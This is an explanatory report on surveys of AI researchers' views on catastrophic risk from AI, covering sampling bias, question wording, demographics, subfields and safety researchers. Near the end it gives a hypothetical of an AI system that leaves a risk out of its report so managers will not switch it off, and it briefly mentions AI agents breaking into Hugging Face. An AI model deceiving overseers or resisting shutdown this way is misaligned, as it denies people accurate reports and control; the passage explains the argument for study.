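Grace and colleagues checked for non-response bias by looking up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant link with opinions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so correcting for them would probably change the results little.

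This is much more reassuring about demographics than about opinion. Two academics of the same age, gender and citation count can differ widely in how much they fear AI, so a sample could match the population on every characteristic that Grace and colleagues looked up and still contain too many worried people.

Dropping out is a smaller problem. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that the median answer to the extinction question would still be 5% even if everyone who left early or skipped that question had been the least concerned.

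But another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Some of them may have disliked what they saw. Scientific American reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. If all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 10% chance, the share giving at least 10% would be 32% of everyone who opened the survey, instead of 38%.

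People may also have recognised the organisers, because the invitation named some of them and linked to earlier surveys that had received a lot of press. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of organisations known for their work on existential risk, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, but says this was not a careful experiment. In 2024 the organisers let people who declined explain why. Only a dozen did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

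AI safety researchers were probably more eager than most to respond. Grace reports that a few wrote in to check that colleagues had been invited. However, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them had given at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, removing them would lower the share of respondents who gave that answer from 38% to about 31%. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%.

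The Harvard audience knew what the event was about before coming, whereas most people invited to the AI Impacts survey probably did not know that it would ask about extinction. This is the best reason to expect a much smaller bias in the survey. Probably between a fifth and two-fifths of the researchers on the list would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Only the opinions of people who did not reply could narrow that range. One participant in the January 2024 discussion suggested inviting about 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. AI Impacts agrees that paying some people much more and seeing whether the answers change would help measure the bias.

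### Do the questions presuppose the risk?

Dietterich objected to the questions themselves, a problem that even a perfect sample would not fix. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion, and that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions about extinction did not specify how AI would cause it.

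O'Donovan and colleagues argue more broadly that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also object that the survey doesn't let respondents frame the risks in their own way, and note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Critics quoted by Scientific American pointed to the organisation's funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned about the dangers of AI.

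Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. People had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey shows this is false even if the probabilities are poor forecasts. Grace added that half the respondents received questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Grace also said that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there was little incentive to please the funders, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias.

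Dietterich is right that the 38% figure depends on assuming that HLMI will exist. Without that assumption, researchers who doubt it ever will would give lower estimates. But the three questions about extinction did not include the assumption, and the shares giving at least 10% were higher, at 41% to 51%. Respondents may still have had the assumption in mind, but it can hardly be the main source of their concern. Van Erven's objection also has a partial answer, since the version that named loss of control as the cause did not produce lower estimates, although it did not specify how people would lose control.

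Michael and colleagues asked a similar question without requesting a probability. In their 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. About 5% of the target population took part, so low response is a problem here too. But the result suggests that AI Impacts did not create the concern just by asking for percentages.

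The exact percentages are harder to defend. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the other graduates' by a factor of nearly a million. Grace doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly, and argues that someone who means one in a million would more naturally type 0% or 1% than 5%. That is plausible, but a much weaker effect would still matter, since many people might write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but not impossible".

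This problem matters less for explaining why researchers disagree. If the format inflates everyone's estimates by a similar amount, comparing two groups of respondents can still show which is more worried.

### What one worry leaves out

UCL's question doesn't suggest extinction to respondents, but it does presuppose that they are worried about something, and in 1.4% of the answers they said they were worried about nothing. UCL also asked for only one worry, so the answers wouldn't distinguish a researcher who ranked extinction second among three serious worries about AI from one who thought the idea absurd.

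The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided its categories. It counted "disempowerment" (1.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "safety" (1.6%) separately from existential risk and from alignment and control. One answer under "disempowerment" feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what AI Impacts asked about. The five categories add up to 12.0%, or less if some answers fell into more than one. Existential risk and alignment together could reach 7.4%, which would put them fourth, just ahead of job losses. Karanam says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

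Some fears of catastrophe may also be counted under "malicious use", the largest category at 10.6%. In the AI Impacts survey, 73% of respondents thought that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Someone who wrote about that danger to UCL might well have been placed in this category. But the category also includes people who reject the fear of rogue AI, such as the respondent UCL quotes as an example, who instead blames the people who deploy much less intelligent systems.

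O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the free-text answers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. The answers show that most researchers' main worries are misuse and social harm, but not that researchers think superintelligence is unlikely, because the question was not about likelihood and 51% of the same respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable.

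### Opinions from the summer of 2024

UCL's answers also all date from June and July 2024, although the team published its first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025 and the paper with the 3.4% figure in March 2026. The respondents had not yet seen AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, or OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. Such events probably affect answers to a question about a person's biggest worry, because a single vivid incident can replace one worry with another even if the person's probability estimates barely change. The 3.4% is therefore a poor guide to what researchers would write today.

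The AI Impacts figures, from 2023, are older still, but the organisation has since announced results from its 2024 survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The risk estimates from that survey are fairer to compare with UCL's results than the 2023 estimates are, because both surveys ran in the same year.

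The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 is more recent, but its question was about policy rather than probabilities or greatest worries. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests the monthly expert survey LEAP as a partial remedy for the weaknesses of such polls. LEAP's organisers question the same panel repeatedly, so they can track changes in each member's opinions. A panel can still be unrepresentative if the people who agree to join it are unusual, but changes in its members' answers cannot result from a change in who was asked.

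## Do seniority, gender, country or politics predict concern?

Senior researchers see almost as much risk in AI as their junior colleagues. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues measured seniority in three ways and compared groups by the share who gave extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at least a 5% chance.

| Measure | Group | Share giving at least 5% |
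|---|---|---|
| – | All respondents | 57.8% |
| Citations | 100 or more | 62.3% |
| Citations | 1,000 or more | 59.0% |
| Citations | 10,000 or more | 56.3% |
| Start of PhD | 2018 or earlier | 58.8% |
| Start of PhD | 2013 or earlier | 58.5% |
| Start of PhD | 2003 or earlier | 54.7% |
| Time in current field | 5 years or more | 54.4% |
| Time in current field | 10 years or more | 51.4% |
| Time in current field | 20 years or more | 48.0% |

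Citations and PhD dates hardly matter. The most-cited group is within two points of the overall figure, and those who started a PhD by 2003 are about three points below it. Time in the field matters more. The share falls steadily with more years in the field, to almost ten points below the overall figure.

The gap between veterans and newcomers may be larger than the table shows, because its groups overlap and it has no row for newcomers. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. If the group with five years or more, at 54.4%, is therefore about half the sample, the figure for the newer half would be roughly 61%, 13 points above the 20-year veterans. But Grace and colleagues do not give the size of each group, and a related chart on forecast dates splits only 208 people by time in the field. With 50 veterans, the standard error of their figure would be seven points,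 so the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large.

A second survey makes a small difference more plausible. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) found that older AI scientists in the United States rated the technology's social risks slightly lower. A 30-year age gap was associated with a difference of roughly a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, with politics, gender, research field and news habits held constant. The risks were harms such as job losses and inequality rather than catastrophe.

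Neither survey can show whether long experience reduces concern. People who entered AI before 2003 had seen confident predictions fail, while those who entered after 2018 have seen only rapid progress, so the two groups may have differed in their level of concern from the start. Experienced researchers who were worried may also have been more likely to leave the field.

Professors, who are nearly all senior, also seem about as optimistic as other researchers. In a 2023 Generation Lab survey cited by Grace and colleagues, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI would end up. A similar share of AI Impacts respondents, 68%, thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, although the questions differed.

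### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

The public sees a much sharper division because three of the field's most famous senior researchers disagree openly. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks this fear is misguided.

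Hinton changed his mind in early 2023, at the age of 75. When he left Google that May, he told The New York Times that he had previously thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He shortened that estimate because of the abilities of large language models. He had also come to think that digital minds might have a basic advantage over brains, since many copies of one model can each learn something different and share it almost instantly. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. In September 2026, Chivers reported that "top AI pioneers" had backed Paul Christiano's warning about loss of control. The article included a photograph of Hinton, so he was presumably one of them.

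Bengio changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT was released. Its command of language persuaded him that human-level AI might be years away rather than many decades, and that nobody yet knew how to control it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI without goals of its own. He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

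LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argues that today's language models lack basic abilities such as planning and understanding the physical world. He also argues that the desire to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, so engineers can build capable systems without it. He began 2026 at AMI Labs, a company he founded to pursue a different route to human-level AI.

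Seniority cannot explain why these three disagree, because all of them are senior. It also cannot explain why two of them changed their minds, because both had already been eminent for years. Their disagreement is roughly what one would expect from the survey. Among respondents with at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so a random three from this group would include people on both sides about three times in four. But journalists do not pick researchers at random, and a disagreement between prizewinners makes a better story than agreement.

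### Does a field change when its leaders die?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth prevails more because its opponents eventually die than because they change their minds. If this applied to AI risk, concern would spread mainly as older, unconcerned researchers left the field.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of the idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, then compared their subfields with similar ones whose stars were still alive. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published about 8% more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The researchers found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling journals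 or grants. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star within the star's own subfield.

This is good causal evidence, because the timing of an early death has little to do with where a subfield was already heading. But the study measured who published what, so it does not show that anybody changed their mind, even though the collaborators published fewer papers. It might help explain why young researchers avoid a topic that a leading figure dismisses, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

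Planck's idea also fits AI poorly. Two of the field's best-known senior researchers are among those warning about the risk, and they changed their minds within months. Veterans leaving the field wouldn't change the survey results much either, because AI has grown so fast that newcomers already dominate the average. If a tenth of the AI Impacts respondents had spent 20 years or more in the field, removing all of them would raise the share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance from 57.8% to about 59%.

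### Women expect less benefit

The largest demographic gap in any of these surveys is between men and women, but it concerns optimism about AI in general. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the women. It also found that 53% of the men and 30% of the women were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life.

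A gender gap on a question that runs from positive to negative doesn't show that women in AI are more afraid of it, because someone who expects little good can give the same answer as someone who expects great harm. Bao asked about risks and benefits separately. Men rated the benefits a fifth of a point higher than other respondents did on a seven-point scale, but their ratings of the risks did not differ significantly. Bao's survey was in spring 2022, before ChatGPT, so the gap may have changed by the time Pew asked its questions.

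Grace and colleagues found that women in the AI Impacts survey generally expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI than men did, giving less weight to both disaster and great success. Only about one in ten invited researchers were women, and the paper does not report the size of the difference.

Women seem to worry about different things from men. When the UCL team asked researchers for their greatest worry about AI, 8% of the women and 4% of the men named bias, meaning unfair results from AI systems. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected marginalised groups of researchers to set different priorities, partly because of their position in society. A woman who has faced discrimination at work may find it easier to imagine software that discriminates. Women may also be more likely to work on fairness in AI, which would explain some of the gap.

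Even so, only a small minority of both men and women worried most about bias. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report a gender gap in how often people named existential risk.

### Where researchers studied

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2023 their forecast was 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined. They also answered the questions about outcomes differently:

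| Region of first degree | Median for "extremely good" outcome of HLMI | Median for "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | Median for human extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| North America | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The Asian-educated group was therefore more hopeful on the question about good and bad outcomes but more fearful about extinction. One reason may be that the outcomes question asked respondents to assume HLMI would exist, while the extinction questions did not. People who are confident that HLMI will arrive soon have less reason to lower their estimate of extinction risk to allow for the chance that it won't. The difference between 5% and 10% may also be smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers.

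These results group researchers by where they studied as undergraduates, not where they work, so someone who took a degree in Beijing and has spent 15 years in California counts as Asian-educated. "Asia" also combines China, India, Japan and many other countries, so the results shouldn't be read as national attitudes.

The UCL team wanted to compare its worldwide sample with surveys of the British public, so it also checked whether UK-based researchers differed from the rest on any major issue. It found no substantial differences. The survey was only in English, though, which may have left out researchers whose opinions draw more on debates in other languages.

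### Politics and trust in scientists

The best evidence on politics comes from Bao's survey of 2,352 US-based scientists who had published on AI. Respondents rated how likely AI was to bring various benefits and harms. Bao then used a statistical model to sort the 2,199 respondents eligible for analysis into five groups with similar answers. The largest group, at 41%, was "ambivalent" and expected both high benefits and high risks. Another 23% were "supportive" and expected high benefits and low risks, while 21% were "skeptical" and expected low benefits and high risks. The rest had weaker opinions.

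The sizes of these groups depend heavily on the method. A later analysis, *AI scientists’ and lay publics’ views of AI’s social impacts* (Bao, Calice and Brossard, 2025), had the same number of respondents but used a different technique to group them. According to O’Donovan and colleagues, it put 40.9% of scientists in the ambivalent group and 20.6% in the positive one, much as before, but only 9.5% in the sceptical one. Of the public, 21.2% were ambivalent, 4.4% positive and 25.3% sceptical. Scientists were more hopeful than the public in both analyses, but it is hard to say how many scientists were sceptics.

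The sceptics were the most liberal of the five groups in the dissertation. Bao placed respondents on two five-point scales from liberal to conservative, one for economic issues and one for social issues. Each step towards the conservative end lowered the odds of being sceptical rather than ambivalent by 25% on the economic scale and 28% on the social one. More conservative scientists also saw fewer risks and more benefits overall.

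Bao's list of harms may have exaggerated the effect of politics. Three of the four in the analysis were worse inequality, threats to personal liberty and job losses from automation, which are familiar concerns of the American left. The benefits included national security and fighting terrorism, which conservatives tend to stress. Bao did not ask about systems escaping human control, which a conservative scientist could fear while rating all of those harms as unlikely. The nearest question was whether advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its "unknown risks". The sceptics disagreed most strongly, scoring 1.8 out of 5 on average, against 2.7 for the supporters. That suggests a more general caution, but it doesn't measure how likely they thought extinction was.

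Bao also measured deference to scientific authority. Respondents who agreed more strongly that "scientists know best what is good for the public" saw more benefits and fewer risks in AI. The odds of being supportive rather than ambivalent were 27% higher for each step up the five-point scale. Scientists who trust their profession may expect it to solve whatever problems AI creates, or people whose own work on AI is going well may come to think more highly of scientists' judgment.

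Scientists who followed political news tended to see more risk, and this link was stronger than the links with ideology, deference or age. Scientists may learn from the news about harms they would not meet in the laboratory, or worried scientists may read more news.

All these differences are small compared with the disagreement they leave unexplained. Politics, deference, news habits, age, gender, research field, collaboration with other disciplines and views of AI's benefits together accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how risky Bao's respondents thought AI was. Two scientists who matched on all of these would still typically differ about 95% as much as two chosen at random.

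## Do researchers in different subfields judge the risk differently?

Researchers who publish at different machine-learning venues give similar forecasts of AI progress. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the four venues added to the survey that year. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were about three months apart. For 35 of the 38 milestones compared, the gap was under seven months. The widest gap, about six years, was for the automation of every occupation, which was also the milestone respondents thought was furthest away.

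A conference is a poor stand-in for a subfield, though. All six venues publish work on many areas of AI, and 529 people had published at both an old venue and a new one. Even if vision researchers were much less worried than language researchers, each group would include both, and the averages could match. The detailed comparison also covers only forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent which area of AI they had worked in longest, but they give no risk estimates by area.

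### AI safety researchers

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports answers from 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that it will be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Individual answers ranged from 2% to 98%.

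In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey before attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk. Their median estimate for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and their mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

| Group | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues | October 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years | 41% gave at least 10% |
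| Language researchers | 2022 | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
| Researchers on long-term AI risk | May 2021 | Chance of a drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers intended | Median 30% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |

The closest comparison is between the conference authors, whose median was below 10%, and the safety leaders, whose median was 25%. But the leaders' question did not mention AI, so their answers could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. It also asked about "permanent human disempowerment" without requiring that this be as severe as extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. The leaders also answered more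 than two years later, after a great deal of progress in AI.

A fairer comparison would put the same question to every group at the same time. Karger and colleagues did this in a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose results Grace and colleagues cite, by asking how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. With only 15 such specialists, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38%. In this small sample, the AI experts' median was closer to the existential-risk specialists' than to the superforecasters'.

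Safety researchers' views also vary more than outsiders might expect. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a permanent, drastic loss from unsolved technical safety problems. In the 2021 survey, only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations gave a similar outcome more than a 10% chance. Some opinions had probably shifted since 2017, as Bensinger suggests, but even he, a member of the field, seems to have overestimated how worried safety researchers were.

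### AI ethics researchers

There is no comparable figure for AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Conitzer and Stuart Russell chaired a chapter on ethics and safety in a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025). They call it misleading to divide the field into ethics researchers who care about present harms and safety researchers who care about future ones. They attribute the split between the two communities mainly to how willing each is to speculate about the future. In their account, academic AI researchers had learned to avoid speculation, so they gave more support to people working on immediate harms, who built up their own conferences. The two communities have still campaigned together against lethal autonomous weapons.

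An ethics researcher may therefore decline to estimate the chance of extinction even if they don't believe it is low. Others object to the idea of AGI. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus and makes bad science worse, and that researchers should set more specific goals. A researcher could accept this and still fear that companies pursuing AGI will build something dangerous.

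Sublime (2025) goes further in *The AI Race*, arguing that deep neural networks, the basis of nearly all current AI, are poor candidates for AGI and that the threat therefore lies in the limitations, uses and weak regulation of present systems. If Sublime is right about the technology, present harms are the obvious priority. A researcher who expects the same networks to lead to AGI has much more reason to worry about losing control. The disagreement between subfields may therefore depend less on what researchers study than on whether they expect current methods to lead to AGI.

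### Will current methods lead to AGI?

The best-known survey on this question accompanied the AAAI report. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, brought together 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025 to write about 17 topics. AAAI's survey of its wider community received 475 responses, 67% from academia and 19% from corporate research. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported this as doubt about language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

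The 76% may not describe all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the AGI questions worked the same way, the 76% describes only those interested enough in AGI to answer them.

Many respondents also had a specific reason to doubt that scaling up neural networks would produce human-level reasoning. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what it requires. These techniques come from an older tradition in AI and apply explicit rules and logic instead of learning patterns from data. The 76% may therefore partly reflect the traditions in which AAAI's community trained, and a survey of people who train large language models might have had quite different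 results.

Progress since then has weakened the sceptics' case. In December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Less than two years later, an OpenAI model had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Developers had also found new ways to train models to reason and turned them into agents, so a sceptic could fairly say that the question, as worded, was about scaling alone. But the progress is still evidence against reading the 76% as a sign that very capable AI was far away.

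Researchers can also doubt that scaling will work without dismissing the risk. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* quotes Russell criticising the vast investment in scaling, yet he has warned about advanced AI for years. LeCun also doubts scaling but does not share Russell's alarm. Russell's warning about badly specified goals applies to any highly capable system, however it is built, so his doubts about scaling may affect when he expects the danger but do not remove it.

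### Does expecting AGI go with more concern?

The UCL survey is a more direct test because the same people answered questions about AGI and about their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

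The 5% and 1% probably apply to existential risk and alignment separately, since the two categories together could account for up to 7.4% of all answers. If so, the half of respondents who thought AGI inevitable gave roughly three-quarters of the answers about existential risk. Expecting AGI therefore seems nearly necessary for ranking extinction first, but it is far from sufficient, since about 95% of those who expected AGI named something else.

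Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This makes sense if the belief mainly makes AI seem more consequential. Someone who expects AGI can hope for cures and abundance or fear a loss of control, while someone who thinks it is a fantasy has little reason to do either. If so, the belief helps explain which researchers join the argument about catastrophe, but not which side they take.

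The survey cannot show that believing AGI is inevitable causes the worry. A researcher might first be alarmed by a warning about extinction, then come to see AGI as inevitable because the warning is based on that assumption. Calling AGI "inevitable" also doesn't specify when it will arrive, and the UCL team left AGI undefined, so one person may have had the next decade in mind and another the next century.

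Among people who already work on AI risk, expected AGI dates seem only weakly related to risk estimates. In the 2026 survey of safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Expected dates were more closely related to priorities. Leaders who thought AGI had at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less.

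### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that the people most certain about a technology are those who are committed to it and use it but do not make it, because they see mostly the finished product. Its makers have seen its faults and know which of its tests were weak, so they remain fairly uncertain about it. Opponents, and people committed to a rival technology, are uncertain too, because they distrust the whole enterprise. The trough is the dip in uncertainty among committed users on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

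Nuclear missile guidance, the subject of an earlier history by MacKenzie, is a good illustration. An engineer who tests a guidance system knows how much its accuracy depends on assumptions about conditions in flight. An officer planning with the missile may know only the official accuracy figure. A critic of the missile programme may not believe that figure.

O'Donovan and colleagues say that their results support a similar idea, "distance lends enchantment", and that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it. The evidence for this is thin. The researchers they surveyed disagreed with one another, but each could still have been certain. O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask respondents how sure they were, or compare people who build AI models with people who only use them. On one question about training data, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5%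 of the researchers. That counts slightly against the claim, although the question was about what companies should be allowed to do, not how the technology works.

The AI Impacts survey has better evidence that individual researchers are uncertain. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from HLMI. Asking for probabilities revealed uncertainty that a question about a single greatest worry could not, which counts against the UCL team's criticism that this method hides uncertainty. The answers still do not show whether researchers are less certain than people further from the technology.

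The people who build frontier models are a harder test of the trough because they are closest to the technology. Many of them are alarmed. Over a thousand lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic after years of training large models. The alarmed builders are often less certain than other researchers that anyone can keep AI safe, which fits the trough, since people who have watched safety measures fail have good reason to doubt them. But they are often more certain about what AI will be able to do, which does not fit. Shengjia Zhao, one of the signatories, was confident that superhuman AI was very close.

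Opponents of AI do not fit MacKenzie's model neatly either. Critics who regard AI as hype doubt that it works as its makers say, much as the model predicts. But Yudkowsky and colleagues, who campaign against building superhuman AI, are among the people most certain of its power.

Deciding who counts as close to the work is also difficult. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them, and found that makers and users were often hard to tell apart. The modellers were also sometimes worse than certain users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. Similarly, in AI, a frontier-lab engineer may work on one small part of training and otherwise use the model as a customer would, while an academic who has never trained a large model may spend years finding its faults. Closeness to the work does not guarantee a clear view of its dangers, so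 whether builders are alarmed or calm does not settle who is right.

### Worried before or after joining the field?

Safety researchers may be worried because they have studied the risk, or they may have chosen to study it because they were already worried. That choice alone could produce a large gap between them and other researchers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 young researchers are worried about catastrophe and 600 are not, and that 5% of the worried and 0.5% of the unworried go into safety. The field gains 20 worried researchers and three unworried ones, so 87% of its recruits are worried before they start work.

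Something like this almost certainly happens. If Renata, who makes language models cheaper to train, raised her estimate of extinction from 5% to 30%, she might well look for a job in safety. She would then appear in a later survey as a worried safety researcher, although her opinion changed before her field did. Her departure would also make her old team look slightly less worried. The summit survey's respondents were selected further, because they had risen far enough in the field to attend a meeting for its leaders.

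Studying the risk might still raise people's estimates, and the AI Impacts survey gives a rough idea of how much. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little or very little about them. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. They imply that about 1,000 people in these two groups gave more than 10%, but only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more, which would leave almost nobody among the 970 or so in neither group.

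The medians look more reliable and differ much less. For extremely bad outcomes the median was 5% in both groups. For extinction or similar disempowerment it was 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. Grace and colleagues point out that worried people have more reason to think about the subject, so even that difference may exaggerate the effect of thinking about it.

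Those who had thought most about the subject therefore gave estimates far below the safety leaders' median of 25%. Full-time study may have a stronger effect than occasional thought, and the leaders were asked a broader question at a later date, which explains some of the difference. But selection probably explains a large part of it.

Selection makes agreement among safety researchers weaker evidence than it would be if they had started out undecided. The same applies to researchers who work on making AI more capable, since anyone who thought that work likely to end in disaster had a reason to avoid it. Selection does not show that safety researchers are wrong, just as cancer researchers who chose their field because a relative died of the disease can still estimate its death rate accurately.

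## Does knowing the safety arguments change researchers' minds?

Learning the arguments for catastrophe seems to make some newcomers more worried, but people who know the arguments well still disagree enormously. Safety researchers know them best and worry most, which could mean that other researchers are calm only because they have never studied the subject. If so, teaching them the arguments could settle much of the dispute. The main evidence for this explanation, one small survey, is weaker than it first appears.

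### How many researchers know the arguments?

Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Most of the people contacted were NeurIPS authors. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in the Cambridge AI safety fellowship where Field did the research. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety.

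| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

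According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. An unknown part of the 63% had at least heard the term. People also often don't know terms from outside their own specialism. Over 40% of the same respondents barely knew empirical risk minimisation or Markov random fields, two standard topics in machine learning.

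The basic argument for catastrophe relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give an AI system a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise profit and requires human approval for its plans. The system predicts that its managers will switch it off if they learn about a certain risk. It can't make a profit while switched off, so it leaves the risk out of its report. Nobody gave it a desire to survive or deceive, but doing both helps it make a profit. A system told to cure a disease could reason the same way. The argument assumes that the system plans ahead, understands that people can switch it off, and puts its goal ahead of obeying them. A researcher can accept the logic and still doubt that real systems will meet all three conditions.

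### Tools or agents

Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had used a language model to extract common objections from 42 interviews with AI experts and rewritten the top nine as these statements.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
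| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
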